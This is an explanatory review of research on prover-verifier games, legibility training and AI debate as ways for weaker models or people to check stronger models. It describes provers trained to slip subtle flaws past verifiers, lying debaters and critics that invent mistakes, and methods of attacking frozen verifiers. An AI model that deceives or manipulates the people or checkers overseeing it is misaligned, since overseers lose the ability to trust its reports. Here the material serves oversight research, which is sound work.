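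The verifier should say 1 when it receives "1", but the right response to an erasure is less obvious. Suppose the two bits are equally common, and the prover always sends an erasure when the bit is 0 but sometimes sends the proof when the bit is 1. The more often it sends the proof when the bit is 1, the more likely it is that an erasure means the bit is 0.

| Share of true cases the prover proves | Chance that an erasure hides a 1 | Prover's loss | Verifier's loss |
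|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 9% | 1.32 | 0.17 |

A prover that chose its strategy using the third column would prove nothing, but one that treats the verifier's current behavior as fixed ends up proving every true case. In the middle row, an erasure gets the prover a probability of 33% and a proof gets it 100%, so it gains by sending the proof whenever the bit is 1. As it sends proofs more often, the verifier assigns a lower probability after an erasure, which makes the prover's gain from a proof even larger. This process leaves the prover with a much higher loss than it started with.

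Ordinary gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, is short-sighted in this way. It makes the small change in the prover's weights that would most quickly lower the loss against the current verifier. Anil and colleagues prove that if both players learn like this, and start out using every permitted token some of the time, the prover learns to send "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier learns to say 1 only when it receives that token. Their proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. When they change the prover's updates to also account for how the verifier will adapt, the prover's weights move in the opposite direction, and it ends up sending only erasures.

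The loss functions are the same in both results, and the game collapses only when the prover anticipates the verifier's response. Short-sighted training therefore helps here, though relying on it is slightly uncomfortable. The result also depends heavily on the ban on forged tokens. If the prover could send "1" for either bit, the token would be no better as evidence than the confident speech in the chess game, and no order of play would help a verifier that cannot see the bit. Anil and colleagues describe the ban as a simplified form of the assumption that the prover has a sound proof to send, so their theorem shows that training can find evidence that already exists.

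### Testing a verifier after training has stopped

Anil and colleagues next trained networks on this one-bit problem and on a visual search task. They point out that a verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of success, because the verifier may have learned to spot the prover's "tell", an accidental habit that differs between true and false cases. A different prover might not have that habit, or the same prover might lose it with more training.

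They therefore froze the verifier's weights and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover for 500 more steps in the one-bit task, giving it time to adapt to the fixed verifier. They also dropped the prover and used an optimizer to make the message as convincing as possible. For comparison, they trained other verifiers alongside cooperative provers, which were rewarded for getting the verifier to give the correct answer.

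The one-bit task used 16 tokens and networks small enough to train on a laptop. The verifier found the intended rule after about 400 training steps. Once frozen, it accepted all true cases and rejected all false ones under both attacks. The verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted all cases, true and false.

These perfect scores need some care. The researchers kept training until the frozen verifier's scores reached 1, so the result shows that the networks can get to a sound protocol but says little about how reliably they do. (The tables call the score on false cases "precision", but a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 when half of the cases are true. The zeros must be specificity, the share of false cases rejected, which is also the word the captions use.)

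The visual task used images of 10 by 10 red or blue pixels, each containing exactly one plus sign measuring 3 by 3 pixels. The plus could be either color, but the prover always argued for the same color. The prover saw the whole image and sent the verifier a message of 32 numbers. The verifier could not search the image properly by itself, so it used the message to point four magnifying windows at parts of the image, then took a weighted sum of what they showed.

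During training, the networks learned to use the message to send a location, though nobody had told them to. The prover sent the position of a plus of the color it was defending or, if the image had none, of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier looked there, accepting if it found the plus and rejecting if it didn't. Like the chess prover, which kept inventing pieces, this prover sent misleading messages whenever they could benefit it. The protocol still worked because the verifier could easily recognize a wrong location by looking at it.

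| Verifier and attack in the plus task | True cases accepted | False cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a self-interested prover, then attacked by further training of the prover | 100% | 100% |
| Trained against a self-interested prover, then attacked with optimized messages | 100% | 99% |
| Trained beside a cooperative prover, either attack | 100% | 0% |

With a cooperative prover, training gave the verifier no reason to check the messages it received. The prover had the answer and was rewarded when the verifier got it right, so any code would work, such as one kind of message for "yes" and another for "no". Such a code gives excellent accuracy as long as the prover stays cooperative, but anyone who can send the "yes" message can get anything accepted. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the conflict of interest is useful, because without it, training did not push the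 networks toward messages the verifier could test.

Anil and colleagues ran the training from four random starting points and reported the plus task figures from the best run, at the moment when the frozen verifier did best. They say that its performance tended to fluctuate throughout training, so stopping at an arbitrary moment could produce a worse verifier. For a real problem without known answers, it would be hard to tell which moment to choose. The attacks also don't prove that the verifier can't be fooled, because the optimizer may have failed to find a false proof that would fool it.

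The networks also needed help to avoid the coordination problem. Computing how the prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the players as if both moved at once. They then used the frozen tests to check whether the players had reached the kind of equilibrium that a verifier moving first would choose. A verifier that starts by ignoring messages may never stop, so they first trained the plus-task prover to classify the images until it was right about 80% of the time, which gave its early messages at least some information about the answer. Training it to classify until it stopped improving made the final results worse. In the one-bit task, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update, which also kept the verifier from ignoring messages early on. In the plus task, once the verifier was doing well, they instead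 sped up the prover to as many as 15 updates at a time, and its stronger attacks helped turn a nearly sound rule into a sound one.

### What a single message cannot prove

The location of a plus sign is an ideal proof because it is short, easy to check and impossible to fake. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (published at ICLR 2025), Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) examined how far the theory extends beyond such cases. They found that the theorem about leading verifiers applies much more narrowly than it seems to, because it requires a checking rule that never accepts a false claim.

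This requirement is severe, because a verifier that can never be fooled can handle only problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If the verifier may question the prover, choose its questions at random and accept a small chance of error, it can handle the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply, and the number of replies multiplies with each move. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

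A small chance of error matters little in practice, because repeated checks reduce it, as they did for the conference schedule. Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. Under this definition, a verifier can accept every true claim and still accept, for example, five out of eight false ones. Ten independent checks would reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to below 1%.

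Once they allowed such errors, equilibria no longer always matched valid protocols. They built a game with four possible problems in which a valid protocol is not an equilibrium, because a prover that can fool the verifier some of the time gains by doing so as often as possible. They also argue that an equilibrium can be invalid. The verifier's loss is an average over the problems it receives, so if one problem is very common, the verifier may do best to get that one right and accept more errors on the others.

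A made-up example illustrates the weakness. Suppose one kind of false claim turns up once in a thousand cases, and the verifier gives it a 99% probability of being true. This adds less than 0.005 to the verifier's average loss, so training does little to correct it. But the verifier is badly unsound, and a prover that could choose its claims would choose that kind every time.

Hammond and Adam-Day changed the game in two ways. The verifier may ask questions over several rounds before it decides, and the losses depend on the worst cases instead of the average. Let C be the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and S its highest probability of error on any false claim. The new losses are:

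verifier's loss = C + S

prover's loss = C − S

The verifier is trained to keep both errors, C and S, small. The prover is also trained to keep C small, by getting true claims accepted, but to make S large, by finding a false claim that the verifier accepts. With these losses, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an equilibrium, or close enough to one, of the game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. In theory, this extends the game from problems in NP to those in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues had already shown that debate between two advocates reaches the same class. A verifier that questions two provers who cannot talk to each other can check problems beyond that class.

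The new game is harder to train, because nobody can use a finite set of examples to measure the worst case over all possible problems. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for the problems on which the verifier does worst. To handle the order of play, they describe a method in which the prover learns faster than the verifier, and the verifier's updates take the prover's likely response into account. They didn't use these methods in their experiments, so the results don't test the theorem very directly.

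In one experiment, networks had to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points joined by lines, were the same graph drawn differently. The verifier network was too shallow to decide this alone. When it could ask the prover questions, it learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly, apparently because a good line of questioning is simple. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other. With a single message from the prover, the verifier did not improve. A full list of matching points would be a short, checkable proof, but the networks' messages could name only a pair of points, so the prover could not send it. The failure therefore probably has little to do with the limits of NP.

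The other experiment is closer to practical use. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, had the task of convincing the smaller GPT-4o-mini that a Python program met its specification. GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug into half of the programs by changing a median of seven characters. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day retrained both models on the conversations that had earned them a reward. Every protocol they tried gave somewhat more accurate verdicts than a verifier trained alone. Those in which one or two provers answered questions improved accuracy the most, by around 11%. Most protocols also reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

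Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone rejected too many programs at first. It was then trained only on its correct verdicts, many of which were rejections, so it became even more reluctant to accept programs. Debate had the same problem, perhaps because it is easier to argue that one line contains a bug than that no line does. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts in the training data with the correct ones, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the protocols with provers changed little. The verifier's worst-case performance improved under every protocol, especially debate.

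Hammond and Adam-Day also raise an objection to the whole approach. These games train the prover to mislead the verifier whenever the claim is false, and a model that becomes good at this might also manipulate people. The risk is negligible for a prover that sends the coordinates of a plus sign, but greater for GPT-4o, which practiced persuasion in ordinary English.

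## Language models trained to convince a checker of mathematics

Hammond and Adam-Day's prover had a reason to mislead only when the program it was defending contained a bug. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues told their prover to mislead the verifier half of the time by writing a convincing incorrect solution (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). The rest of the time, they told it to write a convincing correct one. The problems were grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

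The aim was legibility, meaning reasoning clear enough for a reader to spot any errors. Ordinary training can destroy it. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct final answers, nothing kept the rest of each solution readable. The prover's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model. The judges' accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a check would be most useful.

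### One round of the game

In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. They use half of the training problems and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, which a program labels by comparing their final answers with the known answers. In the first round, the solutions come from a prover that has not yet played the game, so the wrong ones contain its natural mistakes. Later rounds add solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.

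The verifier then stops learning, and the prover trains on the other half of the problems. The same network plays both the helpful and the sneaky role, with a prompt assigning one at random. The sneaky prompt instructs the prover to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to point it out. Training continues until the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's right ones. The new solutions then join the next verifier's training data. Both models are reset to their original weights between rounds, so only the solutions carry over.

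The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. When the prover is in the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.8 above the average earns 0.8, and a wrong one with the same score loses 0.8. Any solution that scores at or below the average loses 1, whether it is correct or wrong. In the sneaky role, wrong solutions earn the positive rewards and correct ones the negative.

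This design removes the incentive that made the chess game collapse, where false claims earned as much reward as true ones. The helpful role loses reward if it is convincing but wrong. The sneaky role still argues for false answers, but the next verifier trains on those arguments with correct labels. The verifier can't do well by ignoring the solutions, because scoring them all alike wouldn't rank the right ones above the wrong ones. The verifier also commits first, which Anil and colleagues had found to be the safest order.

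Keeping solutions from earlier rounds helps prevent a different failure, in which the verifier learns to reject the latest trick but forgets how to reject an older one. As OpenAI describes the intended effect, a trick that worked in one round no longer convinces the next verifier, so the prover has to find a new one.

The penalty for unconvincing solutions looks odd, since a helpful prover can lose more for a correct solution that scores badly than for a wrong one that scores well. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a more obvious reward, which was a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit the role and the verifier's score otherwise, but it worked worse. They attribute this to the two roles quickly settling into different styles, so that the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics. Anil and colleagues had warned about this kind of accidental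 "tell". Under the more obvious reward, a very small model trained to guess which role had written a solution could still do so easily late in training. Under the reward they preferred, it guessed almost perfectly at the end of the first round but hardly better than chance in the last.

The researchers also tested a version closer to the chess game, with no roles and a prover rewarded with the verifier's score whether or not its solution was correct. They ended each round when the prover's accuracy dropped below 20%, then trained the next verifier on its solutions. The prover generally took longer to reach this point in later rounds, so a verifier can become harder to fool even when the prover's reward doesn't depend on correctness. However, a small pilot study found no significant improvement in how accurately people judged the solutions.

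### Harder to fool, easier to read

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool them, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps each attack needed. Attacks generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computation. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. Other kinds of attack might still work, and the researchers know of no simple way to test them all.

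Training went badly when the verifier was either very small or as large as the prover. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. Asked for a man's age, one prover wrote sentence after sentence about introducing useful notation and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became good at mathematics, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They acknowledge that poor settings could also explain both failures.

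The sneaky solutions became subtler as the verifiers improved. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The sneaky prover from the first round correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. The sneaky prover from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, so it gets 15 for Shawna's age and 75 for her father's. All of its multiplication is correct, so a reader has to compare each step with the problem to find the mistake.

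In the main human study, 75 people judged solutions from the helpful prover and the comparison models, without calculators or scratch paper. They had 45 seconds per solution and made 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, they became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, although the prover had become much better at mathematics. Training against a small model had therefore helped human readers, which surprised the researchers.

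The wrong solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the study doesn't show how well people resist deliberate deception. Only the pilot tested that, with ten people who had a minute for each solution. They judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, as one would expect if the flaws were getting subtler. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the decline is real, the same training makes a model's solutions easier to check when it is prompted to be helpful and harder to check when it is prompted to be sneaky.

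### The legibility tax

Making the helpful prover's solutions readable limited its accuracy gain to about half of what training for correct answers alone produced. On the grade-school test, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

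One likely cause is that the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present its proof. The steps that help a model reach an answer may not be the ones that help a reader check it, just as a mathematician's scratch paper differs from the published proof. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggest that their experiment may overstate the tax, because a second model could turn the first one's working into a readable proof. The size of the tax also depends on when training stops. They could have stopped training the correctness-only prover earlier, when it was less accurate but more readable, but they knew of no principled way to choose when.

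More recent models show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, gave weaker models increasingly long portions to continue, and measured how often they reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness, so a model can be both accurate and useful to weaker models. The study measures how much reasoning helps a weaker model that continues it, which is related to, but different from, how well that model can detect a false solution.

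### A solver and a translator

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, who wrote the paper on decoupled games, used separate models for solving and explaining, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first train a solver only to get answers right and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working as a proof that is easy to check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong. In its sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. A small verifier learns to tell texts with correct answers from texts with incorrect ones. As in the earlier game, it trains on solutions from all rounds so far.

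Kirchner and colleagues define completeness as requiring the prover to solve every problem correctly, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's text whenever its answer is correct. Kim and Lee prove that, in the game where the verifier commits first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier gives a full score to every correct translation, and no text with a wrong answer scores above zero.

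Like Anil and colleagues' proof, this one starts from the fact that a verifier that chooses first will choose a strategy with no loss. If some wrong text could score above zero, the sneaky translator would switch to it, and the verifier would have a loss. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could earn a higher reward by copying the answer instead, because any faithful text earns more than any unfaithful one.

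The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available. Such a verifier could recognize every correct answer without a translation, so the theorem doesn't show that the translator's text makes checking possible. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar theorem with the same weakness. In the experiments, the verifier is a small model that may need help, but the theorem doesn't apply exactly to that case.

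Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model, for the solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the trained solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A prover trained in their version of the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time.

That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kirchner and colleagues' prover kept about three quarters of the accuracy of the model trained only for correctness, while Kim and Lee's version kept less than two fifths. Kim and Lee had changed several details of the training and stopped it at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They also point out that their ordinary prover wrote its proof without reasoning first, which may have caused much of the loss.

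The translator also matched the solver, as expected, since its task was to copy the answer. Kim and Lee did not test with people whether its proofs are easier to check. They observe that the proofs generally became shorter and better organized, but one of their examples shows that shortening can remove a useful step. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The untrained translator wrote out the final step, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated the 126 and then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator from the same round wrote nearly the same steps and answered 126.

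A reader who looked only at the steps might find the wrong answer better supported, because 126 is the last number calculated. To accept 168, the reader has to supply the missing addition. A single example can't show how common this is, but the reward allows it, because the program labels a text as correct if its final answer is correct, even if the steps don't lead to it. Kirchner and colleagues' game uses the same kind of label, so both games can reward a bad argument for a correct answer, as the chess game did.

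### Learning when to give way

In the games so far, the prover writes an argument and someone else decides whether to believe it. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the Critic-Discernment Game, in which the prover decides whether to believe a critic. The prover solves a mathematics problem, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without giving the solution. If it is right, a misleading critic makes up a mistake. The prover doesn't know which critic it faces and must either dismiss the criticism or revise its solution.

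One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of THAT. The prover answered 24, which would be right for four different letters. The helpful critic pointed out that T appears twice, and the prover corrected its answer to 12. Another problem was to find the distance left on a drive across a country, and the prover answered correctly. An untrained misleading critic objected to the order in which the prover had listed two days of driving, but conceded in the same paragraph that there was no mistake. The prover kept its answer.

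The prover wins if it ends with the right answer, either by defending a correct solution or by fixing an incorrect one. The helpful critic wins when the prover's revision is right, and the misleading critic wins when the prover changes a right answer to a wrong one. Wang and colleagues give both critics the same prompt, which tells them the solution is wrong and asks for the first mistake. This keeps their styles similar, so the prover has to consider the content of the criticism.

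The prover could still do well on easy problems by ignoring all criticism. The main model in the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved 85.3% of the grade-school test problems at the first attempt. By dismissing every criticism, it would keep all of those correct answers rather than risk changing them. To counteract this, Wang and colleagues collected conversations that the prover had won and trained it to imitate a balanced set of 10,000 correct first attempts, 10,000 successful defenses and 10,000 successful corrections.

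The critics also trained on their own successes. A misleading criticism was included only if it had made the prover abandon a right answer in at least three of four attempts. Over two rounds, the prover's success rate against the original misleading critic rose from 24.0% to 56.3%, so even this weak critic still succeeded fairly often. The first round barely improved the prover's mathematics, probably because the untrained critic was too easy to resist. The prover improved more in the second round, when it faced a better critic.

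The table compares the full game with the original model, with versions that had only one kind of critic, and with expert iteration, which trains a model on its own correct solutions. The error-detection score, out of 100, accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. "Rechecking" is the net change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model reviews its own answers. For the rechecking and hardest-problem tests, every version received the same additional training in the relevant skill.

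| Test | Original model | Expert iteration | Misleading critic only | Helpful critic only | Both critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems solved | 85.3% | 87.2% | 86.2% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Competition problems solved | 49.4% | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Error detection, competition problems | 64.4 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
| Rechecking, grade-school problems | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
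| Rechecking, competition problems | +1.0 | +0.8 | −3.0 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| Hardest competition problems solved | 25.3% | 22.8% | 28.3% | 29.4% | 29.7% |

On ordinary problems, the game did about as well as expert iteration, which involves no criticism, so these gains provide little evidence about the value of arguing. The game's advantage is clearer in finding errors and in long reasoning on hard problems. The gains also varied between models. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 55.4% to 57.6% on competition problems after one round but fell to 56.1% after the second.

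The rechecking results support the use of both critics. With only one kind, the model became worse at reviewing its answers to competition problems after the game, though slightly better on grade-school problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that a prover with a single kind of critic may come to rely on it too much or disregard it completely. A prover does best to ignore a critic that is always wrong and obey one that is always right, so it has a reason to work out whether a criticism is sound only when it faces a mixture.

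Later work also finds that models need to learn both to resist persuasion and to accept it. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports that an untrained base model gives up more correct answers when it faces its own counter-argument than when it ignores that argument. It also cites an earlier experiment in which training a model only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, led to overcorrection. *ReCrit* (2026) uses a reward that treats correcting a wrong answer, keeping a right one and abandoning a right one as separate outcomes. Models trained with this reward answered science questions more accurately after criticism.

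Another option is to remove bad criticism before the model learns from it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weak model criticize a stronger one's answers, and keeps a criticism only if it is relevant and the stronger model's revised answer is correct. This protects training from misleading advice but gives the stronger model no practice in rejecting it.

### Where the known answers come in

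All three games depend on known correct answers during training. Kirchner and colleagues use them to label the verifier's examples and to reward both of the prover's roles. Kim and Lee also use them to train the solver, and show them to the sneaky translator. In the Critic-Discernment Game, the correct answers determine which critic the prover meets and who wins.

Once trained, the models don't need known answers, so a verifier could learn on problems that have them and then check solutions to new problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility will carry over in this way, perhaps after training on many kinds of problem. They trained on only one set of problems, so they could not test whether it carries over to other subjects.

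Rewarding a model based on known answers doesn't guarantee that it will learn to argue well for the truth, either. Kenton and colleagues based rewards on a judge's votes in the rest of their work on debate, but in a side experiment they trained only the critic and based its rewards on known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

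## One adviser compared with two opposed advocates

The zero-sum debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed bases rewards only on a judge's choice between two advocates, whereas the mathematics games based them on known answers. Each advocate sees the question and gives an answer, then the two take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge picks the advocate who gave the most true and useful information.

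In the chess game, the skeptic both raises objections and decides whether to accept the claim, so rewarding it for finding fault would teach it to reject everything. Debate splits these jobs between an opponent, which is rewarded for refuting the prover, and a judge, which makes the decision but gains nothing by rejecting a claim. When the prover argues for moving the pinned knight to f6, the opponent can reply that the rook on e8 will then attack the king. The prover must then say what blocks the rook. If it falsely claims that a pawn on e6 does, the opponent can ask the judge to check just that square.

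### Lying and refuting a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can recognize. If the claim is true, both advocates do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whose answer could vary by judge and subject.

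"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears a full comparison of the two places. The advocates follow one line of argument until they reach a statement that the judge can assess and the other side cannot answer. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Bali had beaten Alaska.

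The board game Go shows why a single line of argument can be enough. An amateur cannot tell whether a move suggested by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any person, is the best one. But a second copy of the program can play its strongest reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the amateur counts the score. A complete justification of the move would have to cover an enormous number of continuations. One game is evidence about all of them, because each player had every reason to choose the continuation that was worst for the other. (The same reasoning lies behind the proof that debate can reach the class PSPACE.)

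The strength of the evidence depends on the players' skill, since a game between two beginners reveals little about the opening move. A debate about vacations also lacks Go's exact rules for scoring the final position.

The proposal differs from ordinary debating contests in two ways. Nobody assigns the advocates a side, so they may both give the same answer. An advocate can also win by exposing one flaw, even if the other side has made several good points. Without this rule, a liar could win by making more claims than anyone has time to refute. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may find the rule unnatural and keep believing a moving argument after its author has misled them about something else.

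### A digit seen through a few pixels

Language models in 2018 could not debate in prose, so the experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues first trained it to name the digit from randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. They then kept it fixed, because training it alongside the players would have required correct answers, which debate is meant to work without.

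Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. Neither player learned from one game to the next. A search program chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would respond.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins when the liar names a digit first | Honest player's wins when the liar names none |
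|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% is the paper's main result, but the two figures measure slightly different tasks. With random pixels the judge chooses among ten digits, whereas in the debate it only compares the two that the players have named, which helps the honest player. But the liar tried all nine false digits on every image and won if any of them fooled the judge. The last column is a closer comparison, because the judge again chooses among all ten digits and the liar wins whenever the judge is wrong. In that comparison, accuracy improves by 15.0 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

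The difference between the last two columns shows how much a liar gains when it can change its lie as the pixels appear. The lies that succeeded most often presented a digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. A 5 lacks part of the stroke of an 8, but the honest player could not point to the blank space where the missing part would be.

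### Judges who cannot read the story

In later experiments, the advocates were language models and the evidence was quotations instead of pixels. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the judge questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Only the advocates could read the story. A program marked each quotation that matched the story's text, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those.

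Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, assigning the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. They gave both methods three rounds and the same 900-word limit, so debate had no advantage in length. For each argument, the adviser model, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions, and a selection procedure kept the most persuasive. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that much ordinary use of language models has the same structure, because a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

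| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Quanta Magazine's figures of 76% and 54% match the first row, where 54% is the judge's accuracy under consultancy. The unaided judge did no better than guessing. A model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered a large part, but not all, of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the text.

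Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were by using several models and different amounts of selection. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging for using debate in training, although selecting among sixteen arguments is a much weaker pressure than training a model to win.

Part of the contrast comes from the judge's gullibility. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* notes that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Suppose it agrees in 90 of 100 consultations. The consultant defends a wrong answer in 50 of them, so the judge accepts at least 40 wrong answers and is right at most 60 times. In a debate, a judge that tends to agree with whoever is speaking can't agree with both advocates.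 Debate can therefore produce more accurate judgments than consultancy even if neither advocate refutes anything.

Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 whether the result holds beyond hidden stories. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the advocates, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but on the text tasks where nothing was hidden, its advantage over an unaided judge depended on which model was judging:

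- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without the debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better with it (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse with the debate.

The middle two come closest to a weaker supervisor overseeing a stronger system, and they showed little or no benefit. When there was a hidden text, every judge did best when given the text directly, which fits the suspicion that debate helps in those cases mainly by passing on information.

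Kenton and colleagues then examined a less artificial version of both games, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it would have given. That answer was correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. On the hidden-text questions, the judge was more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. The consultant's high accuracy explains this, since a judge that always agreed with it would be right 88% of the time.

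But that judge would be useless as a source of reward, since it would reward all of the consultant's mistakes. Judges noticed when the model had chosen the wrong answer much more often in debate than in consultancy, though they were somewhat less accurate in debate when the model had chosen correctly. That trade-off seems worthwhile for training, because a supervisor is needed mainly when the model is wrong.

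### Training the advocates to win

These experiments tested prompted models. In their 2024 paper on self-play, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained the advocates and observed how this affected the judge. They again used stories that the judge could not read and a program to verify quotations. In each debate's two turns, the advocates wrote without seeing each other's current speech.

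The researchers first needed a judge that was harder to exploit. An unmodified GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant had trained to persuade it. They trained the model further on people's verdicts in 851 earlier debates and 760 consultancies. It became more accurate, and its stated confidence matched how often it was right. They then left the judge unchanged while the advocates trained.

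The advocates started from Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, which first learned to imitate speeches by human debaters and GPT-4. It then debated itself. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each one. A speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the continuations if there were several. Two turns produced three pairs of speeches to compare and four complete debates to judge.

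The model learned from these pairs by a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better of two texts more likely. The standard method records only which text won. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the judge's confidence was c₁ after one speech and c₂ after the other, training aimed for a model that preferred the first speech with probability

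1 / (1 + e^(−7(c₁ − c₂))).

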